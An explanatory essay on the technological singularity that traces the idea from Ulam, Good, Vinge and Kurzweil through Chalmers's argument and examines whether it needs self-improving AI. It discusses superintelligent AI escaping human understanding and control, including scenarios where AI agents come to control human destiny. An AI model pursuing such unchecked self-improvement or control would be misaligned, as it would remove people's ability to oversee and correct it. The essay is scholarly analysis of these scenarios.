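# The technological singularity: whether it needs self-improving AI beyond human comprehension, and which steps in the argument are weakest

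## What the singularity hypothesis claims

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which artificial intelligence (AI) surpasses human intelligence and history stops following its earlier patterns. The best-known route to it is a feedback loop in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to build better AI systems, which then build better ones in turn. The singularity hypothesis is the claim that this self-improvement will rapidly make AI far more intelligent than people and so cause a break in human history. Popular versions usually add that nobody will be able to understand the resulting machines or foresee what comes after them. These additions have a different origin from the feedback loop and need separate arguments.

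### Where the idea came from

Ulam (1958) first applied the word "singularity" to technology in *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his friend, the mathematician, who had died in February 1957. He recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance because its value goes to infinity. Ulam did not record who said what, though later writers credit von Neumann, and his sentence does not mention intelligent machines.

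Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing predicting in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser traces the more specific idea of an explosion to the British statistician Irving John Good, who raised it in 1959 and returned to it several times. In one version, Good (1962) imagined starting from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times as much, but that going from there to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. One could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an explosive development in science to follow.

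*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which many authors date to 1965, contains the most widely quoted version of the hypothesis. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later quotations often omit that proviso, as well as the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine.

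Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the singularity its name. His bibliography lists a short piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983 as his first published attempt at the subject. The idea spread through a symposium paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which argued that technology would soon create minds greater than human, through AI or one of three other routes. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

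Vinge acknowledged that he argued mainly by analogy. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, whereas people can run "what if" questions in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that minds running such simulations at much higher speeds would open a period as different from the human past as the human past is from the life of the lower animals. Vinge also said that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out concretely what technology may do, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but now their extrapolations soon reached it. Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. A machine of the kind Good described, he argued, would no more be humanity's tool than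 people are the tools of rabbits.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the word with his 2005 book *The Singularity is Near*, which shifted the emphasis from a single kind of machine to the whole history of technology. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes his "law of accelerating returns", under which each stage of an evolutionary process, biological or technical, supplies the methods for creating the next, so the rate of progress grows exponentially. As a process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and the rate of exponential growth also rises. When a particular method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, exhausts its potential, Kurzweil expects a new one to replace it. According to the forum LessWrong, he predicts the singularity for 2045.

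### Four meanings of one word

These origins made the term ambiguous. Sandberg counted nine meanings in the literature, including a shift to a new form of social organisation and the point when growth stops accelerating and begins to slow. Much of the debate since then has been about four meanings: an intelligence explosion, a limit to prediction, accelerating technical change, and a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date.

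Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and an advocate of the intelligence explosion, distinguished three of these in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He called them schools of thought and gave each a moderate core claim and a strong claim.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise to superintelligence through successive generations of AI. The core claim is that intelligence has always been the source of technology, so a technology that improves on human intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and the process produces minds far beyond human ones before it meets physical limits. This is Good's sense of the singularity. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), calls it the "core sense" and distinguishes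 it from a loose sense, in which ever faster change has unpredictable consequences.

Vinge used "singularity" to mean a limit to prediction, which Yudkowsky named the Event Horizon, after the boundary of a black hole. The core claim is that a future with smarter-than-human minds will differ in kind from the present and be weirder than most science fiction. The strong claim is that nobody today can predict anything about the world after a superhuman intelligence appears, because knowing what it would do requires being at least as intelligent.

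Kurzweil's school, accelerating change, holds that people underestimate future change because they expect roughly as much as they have seen in their own lifetimes, while technological change feeds on itself and speeds up. The strong version of the thesis is that technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a given invention will arrive.

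Yudkowsky's main point was that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict, so a person cannot consistently accept them all. For example, a forecast of the year 2099 might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim, under which such forecasts are impossible. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, because faster minds would push progress off the old curve.

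In the most literal sense, a singularity is a finite-time singularity, a mathematical curve that goes to infinity at a definite date, as happens when every doubling takes half as long as the one before. Exponential growth never does this, however steep it becomes. Chalmers calls infinite speed and intelligence the "very strict" sense of "singularity", and Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, think infinite progress is plausible as a real event. Such curves can still describe real growth for a time. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, recalls a well-known 1960 model in which continued growth of the same kind would have made the world's population infinite by 2026. Sandberg advises reading the infinity as a sign that some other process must take over before the date arrives. He also regrets the name because it has led people to assume that every technological singularity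 involves a mathematical one and to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

We can sort these uses by three components of a singularity hypothesis, which Thorstad takes from Eden, Steinhart and colleagues' introduction to the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012): a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that the accelerated growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In the version Thorstad targets, the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents, which grows through self-improvement, and the discontinuity comes when those agents are firmly in control of human destiny. An extract from the volume's introduction, on the Eden Study website, describes a "radically different" scenario in which enhancement increases human ability until a posthuman race emerges. Vinge's limit to prediction fits the three components less well, because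 it concerns the kind of break that occurs and does not by itself require any particular quantity to grow.

"Accelerating" can refer to absolute or percentage growth. A quantity that doubles every two years adds a larger amount each time, but its percentage growth rate stays constant. Thorstad points out that most defenders of an intelligence explosion have meant faster-than-exponential growth, in which the percentage rate also rises.

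### Human-level AI, superintelligence and self-improvement

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of AI. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. Superintelligence far exceeds the best people in practically every intellectual task, which is close to Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. By "far", Chalmers means that the machine surpasses the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human surpasses a mouse. Other authors use numbers, including two cited by Thorstad who set their minimum at a hundred to a thousand times the human level.

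These claims assume that one can compare the intelligence of very different systems on a single scale. Chalmers acknowledges this assumption but avoids part of the dispute over it by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, so a machine can count as superintelligent whether or not it is conscious. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) also define intelligence by what an agent can achieve, namely how efficiently it can steer the world towards its preferences across many domains.

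Recursive self-improvement is AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build the next, whether or not progress accelerates. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for a system that improves its own capacity to improve, but also reports a looser taxonomy with a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed algorithmic framework, with diminishing returns. In the strong form, the method of improvement gets better as well. In the paper's terms, recursive self-improvement is the mechanism, an intelligence explosion is the process it may drive, and a singularity is the hypothesised end state.

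### The five steps

The full story, from AI that does research to a future that nobody can foresee, has five steps.

1. **Automation:** AI systems can do the work of AI research without people.
2. **Compounding:** Each improvement speeds up later ones enough for progress to accelerate without more outside inputs.
3. **Reach:** The process continues until AI far exceeds people, before a ceiling or a shortage stops it.
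4. **Incomprehensibility:** People cannot understand how the resulting systems think or what they produce.
5. **Unpredictability:** Nobody beforehand can foresee what happens after such systems exist.

The outside inputs in the statement of compounding include human researchers, chips and money. If AI progress speeds up only because companies keep buying more chips, it is accelerating but not compounding in this sense.

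Automation, compounding and reach come from Good. He remarked that designing machines is one of the intellectual activities in which the machine excels (automation), and he described an intelligence explosion (compounding) that opens a gap between machine and human intelligence (reach). However, his famous passage starts with a machine that already far surpasses everyone, while the five steps start earlier, with systems that only need to be able to do AI research. His 1962 sketch, in which people educate a machine and then ask it for a better design, is closer to the modern argument.

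The ideas of incomprehensibility and unpredictability come from Vinge. He accepted Good's runaway and expected more intelligent entities to create still more intelligent ones on ever shorter time scales, but he was mainly concerned with what this would do to human understanding. He found it hard to say precisely what a strongly superhuman mind would be like. He also thought forecasting would fail, which he expressed through the images of the discarded models and the opaque wall.

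Each of these steps can hold while the next one fails.

Even if AI systems did all AI research, progress would not accelerate if each new idea took enough extra effort to find. Thorstad gives the example of drug research in the United States, where a billion inflation-adjusted dollars paid for more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Machines could take over all the research in such a field without setting off an explosion. The philosopher John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), describes a related position, the "AI+ Thesis", whose defenders expect greater-than-human AI but no explosion. He adds that the practical difference between the two may be small.

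Growth that compounds can still level off. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and for much of the century it grew faster as it got larger. A 2019 United Nations projection, which Thorstad cites, shows it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. AI research could likewise speed up for several rounds and then level off before reaching superintelligence.

Vinge's "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that merely runs much faster, may be an example of an AI that is far more capable than people but still comprehensible. He distinguished it from "strong" superhumanity, which differs in more than speed. A human-like mind running a million times faster than a person could outdo people at a vast range of intellectual work, but a patient person might still be able to follow its individual thoughts. In contrast, Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running at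 very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living.

In chess, an observer can predict who will win without understanding the winner's moves. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong Event Horizon with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, he argues, one must play at its level. But a weak player watching Deep Blue play another weak player could have predicted the winner with some confidence, even without being able to predict Deep Blue's next move or explain it afterwards.

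## Whether a singularity needs self-improving AI

The claim that a singularity requires self-improving AI can mean three things. It may be true by definition, if "singularity" means a runaway process in which AI builds better AI. It may be the causal claim that nothing else could bring about a singularity. Or it may be a claim about odds, that other routes exist but self-improving AI is the most likely one.

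By definition, only the intelligence explosion needs self-improving AI. A limit to prediction, in Vinge's sense, needs minds beyond the human level, but those minds could come from elsewhere. Accelerating change and a finite-time singularity are kinds of growth, and many things can grow. As a claim about causes, the requirement also fails for these three senses, because writers have described routes to each of them that contain no self-improving AI. The claim about odds is easier to defend. The four senses need the five steps to different degrees:

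| Sense of "singularity" | Automation | Compounding | Reach | Incomprehensibility | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes, in the strong version | Yes | No | No |
| Limit to prediction | No | No | Superhuman minds, but not necessarily AI | No, though it is the usual explanation | Yes |
| Accelerating change | No | In technology as a whole, not in AI | No | No | No, and it conflicts with the strong version |
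| Finite-time singularity | No | A strict form, in any quantity | No | No | No |

None of the four senses needs all five steps. An intelligence explosion would still count as one if people could follow the machines' reasoning and had foreseen the results. It might not even need compounding. If automation gave AI research one large boost and companies kept adding chips, AI might quickly reach superintelligence even though its progress could never have sustained itself.

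Vinge was inconsistent about what a singularity in his sense requires. In one passage he calls superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity", and in another he says the essence is "the intellectual runaway". On the first wording, a single superhuman mind would be enough, even if it never built another. The second requires a runaway, though this could happen through enhanced people or networks. The first wording fits his argument better, because he used it to separate his idea from von Neumann's remark, which he took to be about normal progress. Without superhuman minds, he thought, people would get "a glut of technical riches" that they never properly absorbed.

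### Other routes to superhuman minds

Vinge listed four ways technology might produce minds greater than human, none of which requires a machine that redesigns itself. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks might "wake up", together with their users, as a single superhuman entity. The links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

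Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification". He thought it was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because building on a working mind should be easier than finding out what a mind is and then constructing one. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments, and he thought the internet might bring about the singularity first.

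Vinge wrote that the first three routes depend largely on better computers. He imagined that the singularity might fail to happen if hardware performance levelled off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. So three of his four routes rely on computers doing part of the work of designing computers. This is self-improvement only in a weak sense, because software does the routine work and engineers make the decisions, but it shows how hard it is to describe a route with no such help.

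People might also build superhuman AI through ordinary research and ever larger training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system's abilities as depending on the compute used to train it and on algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute a given level of ability takes. Developers can buy more compute and human researchers can raise the efficiency, so the system's abilities can grow without AI doing any of the research.

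Much of the progress so far fits this description. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the best language models of 2019 were barely coherent. In early 2023, the best models did little better than guessing on science questions that demand careful reasoning, and two years later they outscored experts with PhDs. Cunningham and colleagues date the first signs of AI speeding up AI research to the past year, so people did most of the work behind those gains.

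People may not be able to reach superintelligence this way. Cunningham and colleagues warn that progress in algorithms has depended on growing compute, and that shortages of power or capital may slow that growth. If it slows before AI surpasses people, self-improvement could be necessary in practice, even though no definition requires it.

### The loop through chip purchases

AI can also contribute to its own improvement by earning money, even if it does no research. A company can sell the services of its AI system, spend the revenue on chips, train a better system and sell more. Cunningham and colleagues add a similar loop to their model, in which AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more compute and data.

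Whether the loop through chip purchases counts as self-improvement is debatable. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost every technology. A steam engine that pumps water out of the coal mine that fuels it would qualify. If the term requires AI to help with the research itself, the loop through chip purchases does not qualify.

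The same choice of boundary affects compounding, in which chips count as an outside input. If AI earns the money for the chips, one can draw the boundary around the whole economy, which makes them part of the loop. Someone who says a singularity needs self-improving AI and someone who says it only needs profitable AI may therefore be describing the same process.

The two loops need different abilities. Speeding up AI research takes the fairly narrow skill of finding better algorithms, while a system that pays for its successor has to be useful to customers across the economy. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI accelerates at the narrow skill while its wider usefulness lags behind, so the research loop could be strong while the revenue loop stayed weak. By their rough calculation, the feedback loops in AI are not yet strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself,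 though they seem to be getting stronger.

### Fast growth without superhuman minds

In Kurzweil's account, technological acceleration does not need superhuman minds or self-improving AI to start, because his law of accelerating returns was supposedly at work long before computers existed. AI is a product of that acceleration and may add to it, but the trend does not depend on AI.

In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), the economist Robin Hanson also takes a long view of history, but he sees eras of steady growth separated by abrupt switches, which he calls singularities. The population of hunters and gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years, and the farming population about every 900 years. The industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Each switch multiplied the growth rate by between 60 and 250. Hanson also notes that world economic output grew fairly steadily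 from 1950 to 2003, and that no particular technology affected the figures much. He finds little support there for the idea that growth has been accelerating recently.

Hanson estimates that another switch of the same size would shorten the world economy's doubling time to between a week and a month, although applying his own multiples to 15 years gives about three weeks to three months. He admits that the evidence is more speculative for earlier periods, and two well-attested switches are a very small sample for predicting a third.

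Hanson then argues that a cheap substitute for human labour could cause such a jump. It would matter far more than any other invention, because human time and attention go into everything and wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. Even a spectacular advance in a single sector, such as mining or manufacturing, could not cause the jump, because it would affect only a small part of the economy.

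Hanson's candidate is whole brain emulation. Technicians would scan a human brain in enough detail to record every part of every neuron, and combine the scan with models of how each part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. An accurate enough simulation would behave like the original brain, without anyone having to understand how the mind works. Hanson thought the first such machine might cost many billions of dollars, but the first copy might cost millions and the millionth a few thousand or less.

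Hanson gives three reasons to expect much faster growth from copied minds of merely human ability:

- Manufacturers could make new workers far more quickly than parents and schools can raise them, which by itself could double or quadruple the rate of growth.
- The cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so once computers did most of the work, the cost of workers would fall at that faster rate too.
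- A faster-growing economy would use more computers and spend more on developing them, which would make computers improve faster still.

The last of these is a feedback loop similar to the one through chip purchases, but it does not make any single mind cleverer. Hanson says that his forecast does not depend on how fast machine intelligence increases. He considered an intelligence explosion through a series of design breakthroughs interesting but unlikely soon. If he is right about emulations, a society could go through a singularity, in his sense of an overwhelming departure from earlier trends, while every mind in it remained recognisably human.

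A singularity might not even need greater intelligence. *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts* summarises a 1998 paper in which Hanson describes an economy with a slow mode, where people's impatience to consume limits investment, and a fast mode, where only the world's wealth limits it. Based on historical trends, he thought the economy might switch to the fast mode in about a century and a half. He treated whether some new technology could make the switch happen sooner as a separate question.

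### Curves that reach infinity without AI

The purest examples of a singularity without AI are mathematical. For the 1960 forecast of an infinite population, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They assumed that people who can communicate help one another to survive, so that a larger population grows at a higher percentage rate. Their fitted formula was

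N = 179 billion / T^0.99

where N is the number of people and T the number of years left until a particular date. Each doubling takes about half of the time that remains, so infinitely many doublings fit in before the date. They put it at Friday, 13 November 2026, with an uncertainty of about five and a half years either way.

Time magazine reported that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite, and the choice of a Friday the 13th suggests the same. For 1 July 2026, four and a half months before that date, the formula gives more than 470 billion people. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects 8.2 billion for that month, and Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives 8.3 billion, growing by 0.83 per cent a year, based on United Nations data.

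Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained the curve economically. In his model, output is A × p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is the population and α is less than one because the land is fixed. Income per person is then A × p^(α−1), which falls as more people share the land. Kremer assumes, following Malthus, that the population grows until income per person falls back to a fixed level. Better technology therefore supports more people, and the population's percentage growth rate is 1/(1−α) times that of technology.

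He also assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something. An invention costs the same however many people end up using it, so a population twice as large improves everyone's technology twice as fast. If g stands for each person's research productivity, technology grows at the rate g × p. Putting the two halves together gives

growth rate of population = g × p / (1−α)

so a doubled population grows at twice the percentage rate, which is almost exactly von Foerster's curve. Kremer's data run from about 0.0003 per cent a year in a million BC to 2 per cent a year in the 1960s. He also found that among regions with no contact between them, those that began with more people had faster technological change. That is better evidence for the mechanism than the curve alone, because a curve that rises faster and faster could have other causes.

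Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, turned from population to the value of everything the world produces, with estimates from 10,000 BC to 2019. He uses a small example to show why output can explode. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each stock grows from two units to six, and output rises ninefold, to 36. Growth speeds up because better technology makes all the other inputs more productive, and the larger output pays for better technology.

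To allow for wars, plagues and luck, Roodman fitted a version of the model with random shocks. Starting from 2019, this version gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. It has no separate term for AI. The model fits the twelve thousand years of data well overall, but some periods less well. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than it predicts from earlier history, and growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than it predicts.

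Roodman does not expect infinite output either. His model treats innovation as infinitely many tiny steps that spread around the world instantly. Real inventions take time to adopt, and these delays keep output finite. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse. He takes the infinities as a sign that the economy's long-run path is unstable, and he considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion.

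### What the failed date shows

Von Foerster's formula underestimated world population for years before it failed. It gives about 5.0 billion people for 1990, when the actual number, in Kremer's table, was 5.3 billion. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the formula's 2026 date.

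By then the mechanism had long since stopped working. According to Roodman, the growth rate of the world's population peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968, eight years after the prediction, and has since halved. During the 1980s the formula required growth of about 2.4 per cent a year, but Kremer's table shows 1.8 per cent. The population stayed above the formula's curve for so long only because it had started the period above it. The world reached 8 billion people in November 2022, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, but the formula gave about 45 billion for that date.

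The curve had fit two thousand years of data well, but a change within a decade still made the forecast wrong. Anyone who compared only the totals would have noticed the problem about thirty years late, although the growth rate showed it much earlier. Forecasters who use curves of AI progress should likewise check whether each link in the supposed loop still works, and not only whether the latest point lies on the line.

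Kremer's explanation is that if population takes time to catch up with technology, income per person rises, and at high incomes people have fewer children. New ideas continued to make the world richer, but the extra wealth no longer produced proportionally more people to have ideas.

AI could restore that link. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes models in which AI labour equals the available compute multiplied by the AI's efficiency, so better algorithms immediately add to the research workforce. This is one reason the failure of the population forecast does not refute models of self-improving AI. The failure does mean that defenders of these models need evidence about the links themselves.

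Ord adds that a curve heading for infinity may fit part of the rise better than an exponential, and that this part could be brief yet cover an enormous range of ability.

### Cases that pull the definitions apart

Self-improving AI is not sufficient for a singularity, whether or not it is necessary. If AI systems took over AI research, sped it up for two rounds and then ran out of good ideas, Ord would count this as recursive self-improvement, since he explicitly includes gains that "quickly fizzle out". But it would not be a singularity in any of the four senses.

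Suppose human researchers use an enormous data centre to train a system far more intelligent than any person, and the law forbids anyone to use it for AI research. If superhumanity is the essence of the singularity, as Vinge wrote, then the singularity has happened, but without an intelligence explosion, because no AI has built a better AI. This case is the clearest counterexample to the claim that a singularity needs self-improvement, but it is also the hardest to imagine lasting, because the law would have to hold everywhere.

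A machine that nobody can understand is not enough to make a singularity. In 1993 Vinge thought that computer systems were already so complex that they would break down without the knowledge that the people maintaining them pooled on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. If he was right, people were running machines that none of them fully understood on their own. An AI system that did an ordinary clerk's work through reasoning that nobody could trace would be even harder to understand, but it would not break any historical pattern.

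Very fast progress that people still understand is the hardest case to classify. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in just a few years. They expect AI far smarter than people, but this speedup requires only AI that can do the work of human researchers. If scientists could follow every result, given enough time to read, Hanson and believers in accelerating change would still call it a singularity. Vinge, whose definition required superhuman minds, would probably have called it a "glut of technical riches". They would disagree only about the word, since all of them could accept the same description of events.

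### Whether the other routes would start the loop anyway

A defender of the self-improvement story can accept all of these routes and reply that most of them would lead to self-improvement anyway. Vinge expected superhuman minds to create better ones. An enhanced engineer or a superhuman network would presumably be better at designing AI than anyone is now. Emulations with only human ability could be too, because their owners could train a few intensively as AI researchers and copy the best, as Hanson expected for other professions.

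Competition strengthens the reply. Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that banning it would only ensure that somebody else achieved it first. This is a reason to doubt that a superhuman AI would remain barred from AI research for long.

But on these routes superhuman minds come before self-improving AI, so it cannot have caused them. In Vinge's sense of "singularity", the break in history has already begun by the time AI starts improving itself. The reply also hardly applies to accelerating change or to the curves of population and output, which can hold for a long time and then fail, as the population curve did, without producing a superhuman mind.

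Starting a loop of self-improvement also doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, as Cunningham and colleagues point out in reply to Good. A superhuman designer might build a slightly better designer and find the next step too hard.

The reply works best as an argument about odds. If most routes to superhuman minds eventually involve self-improving AI, it will probably be part of any singularity, whether or not it comes first. Companies are also now pursuing this route directly. Ord reports that leading AI companies increasingly talk of handing more of the design of the next system to the current one.

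## The argument from machine designers to superintelligence

Good moved from the first ultraintelligent machine to an explosion in a single sentence. In 2010, Chalmers spelled this move out as an argument with separate premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise fails:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, AI more intelligent than any person will follow soon after.
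3. If there is AI more intelligent than any person, superintelligence will follow soon after.

The conclusion is that there will be superintelligence before too long. Chalmers qualifies every line with "absent defeaters", meaning unless something such as a nuclear war or an effective ban stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose these loose timescales because he distrusted the shorter forecasts of Good, Vinge and Kurzweil. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not by 2100.

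The first premise claims less than the automation step, because Chalmers counts a machine as human-level if it matches an average person, and the average person cannot do AI research. The third premise therefore has to assume most of what the compounding and reach steps claim. The argument does not address whether superintelligence would be incomprehensible or unpredictable.

### Reaching the human level and passing it

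Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an accurate emulation would behave intelligently. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined a weakness in the evolutionary argument in a commentary on Chalmers's paper. Intelligence may have needed extraordinary luck to evolve. Even then, people would find that it had evolved on their own planet, because nobody is around to notice the planets where it did not. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers accepted that such doubts make the evolutionary argument secondary, and he relied mainly on emulation.

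The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that can itself be easily improved to produce more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, because getting better at reproducing does not make people's children more intelligent. Nor is brain emulation, because making an already accurate copy more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Machine learning does look extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer, and both are likely to help. Chalmers adds that if emulation came first, emulated researchers would probably help to find an extendible method.

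Someone could resist this premise by arguing that people are already as intelligent as anything can be, or that human designers happen to be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers finds neither idea very plausible, because it would be a coincidence for evolution to have stopped so close to a limit. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended forever. Chalmers replied that the second premise needs only a small extension, from the human level to slightly above it, and that more intelligent systems would find new methods.

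### The proportionality thesis

The third premise relies on repetition. Chalmers supposes that the first AI more intelligent than any person surpasses its creator by some definite amount. He claims that this AI can then design a successor that surpasses it by at least as much, that the successor can do the same, and so on. After enough rounds, the result is a superintelligence.

The claim holds only if greater intelligence makes for a better designer. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis. Under this thesis, an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. For example, if a machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, the best machine it can design is 10 per cent more intelligent than the best its maker could design.

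Suppose every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last. Intelligence then grows without limit and passes a hundred times its starting level in the 49th generation. Chalmers contrasts this with a case of diminishing returns, in which a gain of 10 per cent leads to a gain of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. There are infinitely many gains, but multiplying them together gives only

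1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

The fourth generation is already at 1.20, so nearly all of the progress happens at once and the later generations add almost nothing. But halving is a very steep decline. The outcome depends heavily on how fast the gains shrink:

| Each gain compared with the one before | First three gains | Final level, if the start is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 10%, 10%, 10% | No limit |
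| 1% smaller | 10%, 9.9%, 9.8% | About 17,000 |
| 2% smaller | 10%, 9.8%, 9.6% | About 130 |
| 10% smaller | 10%, 9%, 8.1% | About 2.65 |
| Half as large | 10%, 5%, 2.5% | About 1.21 |

The proportionality thesis is therefore stronger than the conclusion needs. Chalmers uses a system a hundred times as intelligent as a person as an example of superintelligence. Successive machines can reach that level even if each gain is 2 per cent smaller than the last, though this takes about 144 generations instead of the 49 needed with constant percentage gains. Chalmers allows for this by restricting the thesis to one kind of system and a limited number of generations, say a hundred.

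Growth without limit is not enough either. If each generation's gain were 10 per cent divided by the generation's number (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), intelligence would grow without limit but take about 620 generations to double.

This arithmetic does not include time. The proportionality thesis by itself is compatible with an ascent that takes thousands of years. For 49 generations to fit into 30 years, each can take only about seven months. To support the words "soon after", Chalmers also assumes that AI systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain and so design their successors faster than people could.

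Chalmers gives brief evidence for the thesis. He thinks a 10 per cent gain in intellectual ability would probably lead to many breakthroughs, and so to a gain of more than 10 per cent in the next generation. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance, even though Chalmers considers the difference in their design abilities relatively small.

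A parody that Chalmers heard from a teacher at a talk in Berkeley shows how heavily the argument depends on the thesis. A superteacher is someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since teachers train other teachers, a superteacher could train even better ones, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Almost nobody would accept this conclusion. A teacher who is 10 per cent better probably does not make pupils 10 per cent better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain limits how far they could improve. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone cannot establish an explosion. A defender has to show that designing AI differs from teaching. One difference is that a designer can replace the system's whole architecture, while a teacher has to work with the pupil's existing brain.

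### An explosion without a measure of intelligence

Many researchers doubt that intelligence is a single thing, so Chalmers restates the argument in terms of two more specific capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying: a system with more of it is proportionately better at creating systems with G. H is a capacity that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. If people can build a system with more G than they have themselves, then G will explode and H will rise with it, unless defeaters prevent this.

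For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of scientific reasoning. Better programmers could write programs that are even better at programming, and if programming ability correlates with scientific reasoning, scientific reasoning would improve too. The link between G and H can also be indirect. Chalmers doubts that good designers are especially happy, but he thinks they might be better at creating happy systems, so even happiness could explode if the designers chose to produce it.

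The restated argument can fail in three places, which gives Chalmers his classes of obstacle:

- **Structural obstacles:** No capacity amplifies itself for long. People may already be near the upper limit, they may be unable to build anything better than themselves, or returns may diminish.
- **Correlation obstacles:** Some capacity does explode, but it brings little else with it. Machines might become extraordinary programmers and remain mediocre at science or diplomacy.
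- **Manifestation obstacles:** The capacity to build better systems exists, but nobody uses it. These are the defeaters, and they can be situational, such as disasters and shortages, or motivational, such as a ban or an AI system that does not want a successor.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he thinks a motivational defeater is most likely to prevent an explosion, though he is not confident that one would work. When he discussed the matter with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not block such research, because a foreign power might then succeed first.

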